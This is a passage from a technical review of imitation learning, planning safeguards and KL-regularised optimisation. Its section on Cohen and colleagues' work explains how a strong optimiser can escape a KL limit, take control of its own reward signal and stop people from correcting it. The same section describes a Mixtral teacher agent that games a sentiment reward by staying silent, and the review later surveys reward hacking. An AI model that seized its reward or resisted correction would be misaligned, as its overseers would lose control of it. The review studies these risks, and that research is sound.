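where ε is the error of each round of fitting, γ discounts later steps, and R is the largest factor by which the density can rise along any trajectory. With ε = 0.001, R = 100 and γ = 0.99, this term alone comes to 10 nats. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the guaranteed density ten steps later is only 0.0014, even without any fitting error.

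The team tested the method on three simulated control tasks.

| Task | Recorded transitions | State variables | Actions tried per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper moving to a target | 8.5 million | 12 | 1,024 |
| Spacecraft landing on a pad | 1.65 million | 8 | 8,000 |
| Insulin dosing to hold blood glucose at 140 | 1 million | 2 | 1,024 |

When each method used its best threshold, the planner with a limit on G earned the highest reward on all three tasks, ahead of planners that limited density or ensemble disagreement. A planner with no limit rarely succeeded. The threshold mattered a great deal. The hopper fell over with the loosest limit, hopped to the target with a moderate one, and stood still with the strictest.

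Two features of the tests favoured G. Every planner looked only one step ahead, so the plain density threshold could not account for later steps. When training G for the hopper and the spacecraft, the team also assigned a low density by hand to the points where a recording had ended in failure. They apparently did not do this for the plain density threshold, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

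The guarantee itself assumes deterministic dynamics as well as a correct density and a correct G.

### Adding up steps or taking the worst

The imitation prior sums log-densities over a finite plan, so many likely steps can make up for a very unlikely one. Suppose one 40-step plan has 39 steps at 2.7 nats and one at −5, for a total of 100.3, while another has 40 steps at 2.5 nats, for a total of 100. The first plan scores higher, although its worst step is about 2,200 times less likely than its others. Scoring plans by their worst step would rank the second higher.

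The worst-step rule has the opposite weakness. It treats a plan with one mediocre step the same as a plan with forty, and it can pass a sequence in which each action is familiar but the combination is not. For example, if a driver alternated between gentle braking and gentle acceleration every tenth of a second, no single step would be unusual.

A sum also leaves out anything after the horizon, such as a stationary queue just beyond the end of the plan. The imitation prior gives some indirect protection, because experts look ahead and rarely drive fast towards a queue. This protection is weakest where the recordings stop early or come from drivers with different destinations.

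### Why departures get worse

Even a good limit on later densities cannot prevent every departure from demonstrated behaviour, because a wheel can slip or a controller can miss its target. The outcome then depends on whether the agent can recover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem, known as *compounding error*, for cloned policies in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. With ε = 0.001, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. The quadratic worst case mentioned earlier is T²ε for a task of T steps, or T if that is smaller. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the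 learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

The best-known remedy for drift away from the demonstrated states is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, add the answers to the data and retrain. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same drift in language models that act over many steps, and notes that DAgger can make the error grow linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

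*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that access to the expert does not improve on cloning in the worst case. One likely reason is that the expert's correction comes too late when a mistake cannot be undone. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of its tasks from 50 to 450 steps. The cloned policy's shortfall per step grew strongly with task length. DAgger's grew less, probably because the agent could recover from mistakes. The paper suggests that cloning suffered mainly because the policy could not represent the expert's behaviour, rather than from too few demonstrations.

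*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that DAgger's practical gains may have other causes, such as better internal representations. Another common response is to execute more actions each time the policy is queried. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that this leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound.

### Bringing the agent back

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, use a planner to return to the demonstrated states instead. At each step their method, POIR, adds noise to a cloned policy's actions to generate 4,000 plans of five steps, and predicts where each plan leads. One version rewards every predicted state s by

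r(s) = −min over expert states s_e of ‖s − s_e‖,

so the reward is highest at a recorded state.

The team trained POIR on 200 demonstrations of each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then started the arm further from its usual position. When the task was to pick up a can and place it in a bin, POIR and an ensemble of cloned policies did about equally well from the usual starting positions. When the team increased the spread of starting positions fivefold, POIR's success rate was 20 to 30 per cent higher than the ensemble's.

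POIR initially learns its dynamics model from expert transitions alone, so it has to plan a way back through states where the model has little or no data. Retraining the model on the robot's own experience improved the results. Being close to an expert state also doesn't measure progress, because the nearest one may belong to an earlier part of the task, so POIR relies on the cloned policy's suggestions to move the task forward.

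Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, aim for states from which the robot's existing policy can finish the task, whether or not an expert visited them. From 200 of the policy's own attempts at each task, they learn a value V using the update

V(s) ← (1 − γ) + γ min{l(s), V(s′)},

where l is −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and s′ is the next state. Like Kang's update, this passes back an extreme value instead of a sum. If γ is 0.99, V is −0.98 at the goal, −0.20 fifty steps before it and 0.28 a hundred steps before it. On an attempt that never reaches the goal, it stays near 1.

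The existing policy normally controls the robot. When V, averaged over five networks and three time steps, rises above a threshold, a planner takes over. It searches near the policy's proposed actions for a short sequence with a low predicted V, executes the first few actions, and returns control to the policy.

The team tested this on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with the robot and objects moved from their usual positions. Over 3,000 trials, success rose from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. The planner rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. The monitor intervened in 94 per cent of the would-be failures, but the planner rescued only about 45 per cent of them. Some of the remaining failures came from model exploitation, for instance when the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle.

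In one task, the policy often opened the top drawer when instructed to open the middle one. Opening the top drawer was part of another task in the same set, so a measure of familiarity might well have missed the mistake. The value V rose because the robot was no longer making progress, and interventions raised success on this task from 66.7 to 93.7 per cent.

Crosby's team also tested a fallback controller trained to stay among states from which the goal is reachable. On four of the tasks it averaged 59.2 per cent, compared with 65.2 for the policy alone and 80.9 for their planner. The team's explanation is that a controller trained to stay inside a set gets little guidance on how to return once it has left.

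On a real robot arm opening a cloth lunchbox, the policy alone succeeded in 40 per cent of 120 trials, and the combined system in 60 per cent of 50. The combined system succeeded in all 16 trials without an intervention and in 14 of the 34 with one. All 20 failures came after the monitor had raised an alarm, so the correction was the weak point.

### Choice and luck

So far, the agent's action has determined what happens next, apart from occasional slips. On a road, the outcome also depends on other drivers. Suppose an expert joining a busy road either forces a merge or waits for a gap.

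| Expert's choice | How often chosen | On time when chosen | Chosen and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a merge | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Wait | 80% | 5% | 4% |

The expert arrives on time in 10 per cent of drives, and 60 per cent of those on-time drives involve a forced merge. A planner that conditions the expert's trajectories on punctuality will therefore favour forcing a merge, even though 70 per cent of forced merges fail. This would be the right choice if only punctuality mattered, since waiting works even less often. But a failed merge may mean a near-collision, and the conditioned trajectories contain none of the failures.

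The imitation prior mixes choice and luck even without a goal, because a trajectory's likelihood multiplies the probability of the expert's choice by the probability that it works. The planner controls only the choice. A completed forced merge has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, the same as a manoeuvre that the expert chooses 6 per cent of the time and that always works.

The same problem affects the earlier formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty, which assumed that the planner could choose any distribution over trajectories. Applied here, the formula would let the planner choose how the other drivers respond. It gives action a a weight of

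π_E(a) E[exp(R/β) | a],

where π_E is the expert's policy. If the planner can change only its own choices, the correct weight is

π_E(a) exp(E[R | a]/β).

Let R be 1 for arriving on time, 0 for waiting and arriving late, and −10 for a failed merge, with β = 1. The first rule then forces a merge 16 per cent of the time, almost as often as the expert does, while the second forces one 0.03 per cent of the time. A failure contributes exp(−10), almost nothing, in the first rule, so that rule penalises a severe failure little more than a mild one.

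### Conditioning on average results

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this error in policies that learn to predict an expert's action from a target total reward. In their gambling example, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When given a target of 1, the policy imitates all the recordings with a reward of 1. A third of those are lucky gambles, so the policy's average reward is −0.17, and more data does not help.

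They prove that such a policy can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. The merge does not meet this condition, because another driver makes room in 30 per cent of all forced merges but in 100 per cent of those that lead to an on-time arrival.

ESPER sorts trajectories into groups and trains the grouping so that a trajectory's group does not help predict the environment's next state. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average reward and trains the policy to act according to that label. In the merge example, one group would contain all the forced merges, successful or not, and the other would contain all the waits.

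ESPER raised the best average score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a version of the puzzle game 2048. The maximum score in both is 1.0. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper lists 0.8 for the ordinary method in its table but gives 0.2 as that method's ceiling in its text. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate dynamics model, and its grouping can vary between training runs.

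### Preparing for several responses

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, train separate models of the driver's behaviour and the world's response. Each model has up to 16 settings, which stand for different intentions, such as following closely or keeping a distance. The planner predicts the total reward R_ij for behaviour i and response j, and selects

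max over i of [min over j of R_ij].

The planner therefore picks the behaviour whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In one test, a car follows another that brakes hard at the last moment in half of the trials and speeds away in the rest.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 58.0 | 100% |
| Policy told to earn the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
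| The same policy with a hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Aggressive search with one joint model | 67.3 | 92% |
| Separate models, best worst case | 78.5 | 100% |

The best controller used to collect the data scored 78.6. The advantage was much smaller in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, where the separate models completed 96.3 per cent of drives, compared with 95.3 per cent for the cloned policy and 89.0 per cent for the joint model. A method that learned cautious value estimates completed 99.0 per cent.

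Planning for the worst case ignores how likely each response is. At a busy merge, it is always possible that nobody will make room, so a planner that assumes the worst might wait indefinitely. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot problem*.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, avoid it by planning a reaction to each response. They extend the imitative model to all the vehicles in a scene. The centre of the bell curve for the car's next position now depends on where the other vehicles have been. If the planner fixes the car's random numbers z, the car will therefore follow different paths depending on what the others do. The planner chooses z to maximise

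E[log q(x | φ) + log p(G | x, φ)],

where x contains the paths of all the vehicles and the average is over the other drivers' random numbers. At the merge, such a plan could be to edge forward, go if a gap opens and otherwise drop back. If the other driver's intention became clear in time, the car would arrive on time in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5 per cent of drives, without ever having to complete a merge that nobody had made room for.

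The team tested the planner on three manoeuvres in CARLA in which another driver might or might not yield. The table shows how many attempts, out of 30, the car finished as quickly as an expert would and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitative model, which predicts only the car's own path | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| One fixed path for the car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
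| Chooses the other driver's path as well | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Contingency planner | 28 | 27 | 27 |

The planner with one fixed path reached its destination every time, but always waited for the other car. The planner that also chose the other driver's path assumed the other driver would cooperate, and had a near-collision whenever that driver did not yield. The original imitative model, the main one in the earlier driving experiments, had learned from recordings that included risky attempts, and its plans could not depend on the other driver's response.

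These tests suited the contingency planner because it had few kinds of reaction to learn. Hand-written programs produced the training data, and the other driver either yielded or didn't. Real drivers respond in more ways. In *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Villaflor (2024) notes that drivers on a motorway may yield to a merging car, speed up to make room for it or ignore it, depending partly on how that car approaches.

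In *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep such planning manageable by considering a limited set of driving behaviours and letting all the vehicles react to one another at each predicted step. In one simulated example from Villaflor's thesis, this planner merged in front of other cars, and the car behind yielded. A version that could not predict such reactions did not attempt the merge.

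## Strong optimisers held to an imperfect imitator

A limit on KL divergence keeps an optimiser close to the imitative model, but designers want it close to the expert. The earlier disaster calculations assumed that the expert's probability was the same as the model's, one in a million. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that differences between the model and the expert become dangerous when the optimiser is strong, because it can seek out behaviour that the expert would avoid but to which the model still gives some probability. They were mainly concerned with language models, which developers train first to predict human text and then, by reinforcement learning, to earn reward.

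### Close to the imitator, far from the expert

Suppose an expert never drives over the central island of a roundabout, and an imitator gives that action a probability of 1 per cent. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, KL(expert‖imitator), which is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. An optimiser that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the expert, KL(optimiser‖expert), is infinite because it sometimes does something the expert never does.

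Cohen and colleagues prove the general case with two outcomes. For any ε above zero, let the expert always produce the first outcome, and let the imitator and the optimiser both produce the second with probability min(ε, 1)/2. Then KL(expert‖imitator) and KL(optimiser‖imitator) are both at most ε, but KL(optimiser‖expert) is infinite. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are close to each other.

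Behaviour cloning makes only KL(expert‖imitator) small, so the imitator can still give bad actions a little probability, which an optimiser can then increase. At the roundabout, the imitator drives over the island with probability 1%, so a planner that always does so has a KL(planner‖imitator) of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

### The argument

The argument that a strong optimiser will do this has four premises:

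1. In a new situation, an open-minded imitator gives some probability to actions the expert would never take, because its data cannot exclude them.
2. It is especially reluctant to exclude simple behaviours.
3. Some policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple.
4. An optimiser can find such a policy and make it likely.

If all four hold, the optimiser can get nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if the expert would never have acted that way.

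"Simple" means that a short program can produce the behaviour, however long the program takes to run. "Search all policies and follow the best one" is simple in this sense, although running it could take longer than the age of the universe.

The conclusion is alarming only if earning nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure permanent high reward by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from correcting it. If the written reward captured everything the designers cared about, they would have no reason to keep the optimiser from maximising it.

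### The theorem

The formal version uses an idealised imitator called *Solomonoff induction*. It represents every computable way the expert might behave as a program, and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). After each observed action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its prediction ξ is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the optimiser's utility function, h the history so far, and E an event that has just happened for the first time, such as meeting a roundabout. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π with

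value(π) > v and KL(π‖ξ) < Δ ln 2,

where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d.

The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. K(v ξ(h)) covers a number that the search needs to test whether a policy is good enough. The last step of the paper's proof gives a bound of Δ ln 2, but the paper prints it as Δ/ln 2, which is about twice as large.

The proof pairs every program with a modified copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and from then on it searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, so each copy starts with at least 2^−Δ times its original's weight. Before E, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them. When E happens, the modified copies therefore still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict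 the same reward-seeking policy π. For every sequence of actions a, this gives

ξ(a) > 2^−Δ π(a).

The log-ratio between π and ξ is therefore below Δ ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence. A quantilizer has the same problem, because a limit of 2^Δ on every ratio would allow the same policy.

The bound covers the agent's whole remaining life and does not grow with its length. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the reward-seeking policy diverges from ξ by at most 693 nats in total, and an allowance of 0.01 nats per word adds up to that after about 69,000 words. An agent could also imitate ξ exactly, which uses none of the allowance, until a suitable event occurs, and then use all of it. But Δ depends on the programming language, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to work out what limit would be safe for a real system.

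Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, another common measure, makes the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 lets an optimiser move one percentage point of probability to any action, including one the expert never takes. A finite KL divergence, by contrast, rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the utility, even if the imitator is perfect.

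### Why more data hardly helps

An imitator with more data should probably tolerate a looser limit. In the theorem, the amount of data matters only through K(E), because with more data, more of the simple events are no longer new. After a million drives, "the first roundabout" has already happened, and the next new event will probably take longer to describe.

But it need not take much longer. Reaching a particular time step is an unprecedented event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. Between any step t and step 2t there is a power of two, and its exponent is enough to describe it. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, and after a million million it is 2^40. Writing 20 in binary takes five digits, and writing 40 takes six. A millionfold increase in data therefore makes this event only about one bit more complex, which raises the safe KL limit by about 0.7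 nats.

Proposition 2 in the paper is the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event may lie far beyond the working life of any machine, but the powers of two show that this complexity grows very slowly even if the agent runs for only twice as long as its training data.

### A teacher who stops talking

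Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation and the trained agent wrote the teacher's. A second network rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for more positive replies, and the agent received the rating as reward. The imitator was also Mixtral, so with no KL allowance the teacher would have spoken exactly as Mixtral predicted. Each conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

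The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. A small penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a strategy with high reward, and a large one kept it from ever starting to learn. So they built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. The budget rose gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges are short. If an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes 8, a conversation has room for five ordinary exchanges, which earn at most 5 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

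Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. When the budget was 10 nats, the agent used almost all of it to make the same change, but it could not force the student to be silent, and the budget was too small for the change in spacing.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent named first.

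| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95 per cent margins are between 2 and 5 points, so a larger budget clearly made the teacher worse in the judge's view.

The team then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens but kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average KL per token. Compared with the shorter conversations, the share of the teacher's turns that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 have the same average, about 0.04 nats per token, but the agent with 20 nats gave empty replies more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence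 rather than the average per token.

With ten nats, the agent can be certain to do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But they are guessing about the data, which they did not measure.

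The experiment also did not show that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, which is an important part of the argument. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward. The team also did not vary how unfamiliar the situation was, although the theorem depends on an unprecedented event. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable in a test of strong optimisers, but the results therefore cover only runs in which the optimisation worked.

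### Does it matter that the imitator is uncomputable?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network does not assign a weight to every program. The proof relies on programs that imitate the expert until E and then seek reward. A network may give such behaviour far less probability than 2^−Δ, or may never represent it.

Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, we should worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

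The proof does not depend on uncomputability. If the modified copies hold a share c of the weight in any Bayesian mixture, the reward-seeking policy's KL divergence from that mixture is at most ln(1/c). If c is one in a billion, this bound is 20.7 nats. The objection therefore depends on how large c is for real networks, which nobody has measured. The teacher experiment shows that 20 nats is enough for a great deal of simple behaviour from a real language model, but not that it is enough for a sophisticated plan to maximise reward.

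A small c matters much less without an optimiser. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would itself pose a risk of human extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour. This is compatible with the 2024 paper, because an imitator that gives a plan a probability of one in a billion will almost never carry it out, whereas an optimiser allowed a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from that imitator can carry it out every time.

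### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the averaging imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks its models of the expert by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the expert to choose instead.

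For example, suppose two equally weighted models remain at the roundabout:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the roundabout | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Drive over the island | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Stop | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Ask the expert | – | – | – | 15% |

The averaging imitator leaves 2.5 per cent that an optimiser can enlarge, while the pessimistic one leaves nothing. Filos and colleagues' worst-case ensemble also takes a minimum over models, but it scores whole plans and has no posterior weights for selecting which models to include.

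If the true model of the expert is among those kept, the minimum can never exceed the expert's own probability for any action. Writing ν for the pessimistic imitator and μ for the expert, it follows that

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

for every policy π. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then also a limit on divergence from the expert. If the expert never does something, no policy with a finite divergence from ν ever does it either.

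The true model always stays among those kept with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a thousand, an α of one in 100,000 gives 99 per cent. In return for this safety, the agent has to ask for help. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so requests become rarer over time. But the bound on that sum is

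|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With ten actions and the same values of α and w, it comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁰, which would allow the agent to ask at every step for longer than any machine will run.

In a toy example, the imitator did much better than the bound guarantees. The expert chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the expert. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

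In that example, the true expert was one of the half-million models. No such list exists for people, and the guarantee fails if the true model is missing. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w. Above all, nobody knew how to compute a pessimistic imitator for something as complicated as human language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible kind of expert.

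### An imitator that is too confident

Real networks can also fail in the opposite way, by ruling out too much in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error in simulation, with a KL penalty that pulls them towards a cloned policy. The cloned policy gives a bell curve over actions, whose mean and variance a network predicts from the state. Training teaches the network suitable variances at recorded states but does not constrain them elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance away from the demonstrations kept shrinking during training.

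The penalty can then become enormous. For an agent with mean m and standard deviation s, and a cloned policy with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀,

KL = ln(s₀/s) + [s² + (m − m₀)²] / 2s₀² − ½.

Suppose the means differ by 0.5 and s is 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 nats if s₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 nats if s₀ shrinks to 0.01. The gradient that pulls the agent back is proportional to 1/s₀², so it also grows a hundredfold. The penalty therefore forces the agent to copy the cloned policy most closely where its predictions are least reliable.

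To test whether small variances were the cause, Rudner and colleagues took a cloned policy that achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. The agent learned better with a variance of 0.01 than with 0.005 or 0.001. The smaller values produced very large penalties and gradients, and training slowed or collapsed. Even smaller variances led to numbers outside the range the computer could represent.

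Ensembles, a common remedy, did not fully prevent the collapse. Another, a lower limit on the variance, stops the penalty from exploding but does not make the variance increase away from the data. The team therefore replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action from the actions recorded in similar states. With a single recording and a standard measure of similarity, its variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²) times its maximum. That is zero at the recording, 63 per cent of the maximum at a distance of 1 and 98 per cent at a distance of 2.

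On the door task, agents that used the Gaussian process reached a stable success rate of 90 per cent within 100,000 steps, about a quarter of what the previous best method needed. In a stricter comparison, every cloned policy had the same mean and only the variances differed. Agents with variances from neural networks never succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, while those with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time. On the Half-Cheetah, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen. The Gaussian process gets slower as data accumulate, and with 15,000 recorded steps it roughly quadrupled the training time.

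This remedy would make Cohen's problem worse. A wide variance lets the agent try almost anything in unfamiliar states, which is useful in a simulator, where a fall does no harm. But a strong optimiser with a faulty reward could exploit the same freedom. The pessimistic imitator also avoids copying a guess, but it leaves the decision to the expert rather than the optimiser.

### KL penalties in current language models

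*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, stated that developers used a KL penalty to keep all cutting-edge language models close to a predictive model. By late 2026 this was no longer true. Whether developers use a penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a network learns from people's comparisons of answers which ones they prefer, and its score is the reward. The language model then maximises that score, with a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, often one trained on example answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this penalty as typical, because the language model may otherwise exploit errors in the learned reward. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a specialised model for catalytic materials,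 also includes a KL penalty to prevent drift and "exploitative outputs".

Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, for instance by running the code. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert argues that rewards based on such checks are much less prone to exploitation than learned ones, and reports that the penalty is disappearing from the training of models that use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the developers of Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left the penalty out of their final recipe.

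Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a cap on the probability increases that training rewards. For each problem, the model generates up to 128 answers, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The objective stops rewarding an increase once a token is between 2.5 and 5 times as likely as it was under the version that wrote the answers. That version is replaced every five training steps, so the cap limits the size of each change but not the total distance from the starting model. Microsoft AI used the same recipe for helpfulness and safety training, where rewards come partly from AI judges and learned reward models, so the penalty is absent even for some rewards that a program cannot check.

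The evidence on performance is mixed. According to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025), DAPO's developers suggested removing the KL penalty to improve results. But *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* reports that a method with a corrected KL term scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics. That method also changes how training limits each update, so the gain may not come from the KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL penalty made training collapse when reward came only at the end of a task, but that penalty held the model to a recent version of itself, not to an imitator. These comparisons measure scores and stability, and do not test whether an unprecedented event lets a strong optimiser escape a KL limit.

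Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that this worked better than weakening the penalty. But if each round of training reaches its optimum, the model after five rounds is the same as one trained against the original reference with a penalty one-fifth as strong. Each reset lets the model move further from the demonstrations, whereas the budget in the teacher experiment was a fixed total.

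Even without a penalty, a language model that learns from its own answers tends to stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert cites a 2026 study which found that, of the many ways to succeed at a new task, this kind of training favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model. However, this tendency does not limit how far the model can move, and it gives little protection if the only way to earn much more reward is far from anything the original model would do.

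## When demonstrated behaviour is not enough

The best plan for a task is sometimes far from anything in the demonstrations. Keeping an agent close to the demonstrations stops it from exploiting its model's errors, but also stops it from following that plan. How much this matters depends on the overlap between the situations the model predicts well, those the expert visits, and those with good outcomes.

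### Accurate, familiar and good

| Situation | Model predicts it well | Expert goes there | Outcome is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering back from the verge after a gust of wind | Probably | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Rolling through a stop sign that most drivers ignore | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robot falling over during random movements | Yes | No | No |
| A detour that appears once in the recordings | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

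Careful drivers rarely end up on the verge, so their recordings rarely show how to leave it. *DriveZero* lists recovery manoeuvres among the things missing from driving logs. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes adding synthetic recordings of disturbed or failed driving as a common remedy. Even without these additions, a dynamics model may predict the recovery correctly, because ordinary bends involve similar steering at similar speeds. But an imitative model trained on the original recordings would still give the recovery a low probability density, because no expert needed it.

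With the stop sign, both models work as intended and the behaviour is bad, as with the impatient drivers who cut corners.

A one-legged hopper with an untrained controller moves at random and falls often, so its dynamics model is trained on many falls. A rule that keeps only plans where the model is accurate will allow falling, so the reward has to penalize it.

The detour shows that a dynamics model can also be unreliable where the expert went. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that its models' uncertainty varied greatly even among recorded states and actions, and was high for rare ones.

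A theorem from Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, separates two of the regions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy's return differs from the expert's by at most

2R/(1 − γ) × D + γR/(1 − γ)² × M.

D is the total variation distance between the situations the policy visits in the learned model and those the expert visits in reality. M is the model's average error in the situations the policy visits in the model. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. A distance of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the bound, and a model error of 0.01 adds 0.9.

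The third region is missing because Kolev and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal. Even if the expert earns only 4 out of a possible 10, a policy that matches the expert perfectly has no shortfall under this bound.

### When familiar behaviour is safe

Familiar behaviour is safe only if the demonstrator was good, the agent recognises the scene, and the recordings cover enough of what can happen.

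Even a large dataset may include bad demonstrators. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) enlarges a driving dataset by adding the paths of nearby cars. The method assumes that all the selected cars are worth imitating, though the paper acknowledges that some may drive badly or unsafely. It suggests filtering them out, but that requires a standard of good driving from outside the recordings.

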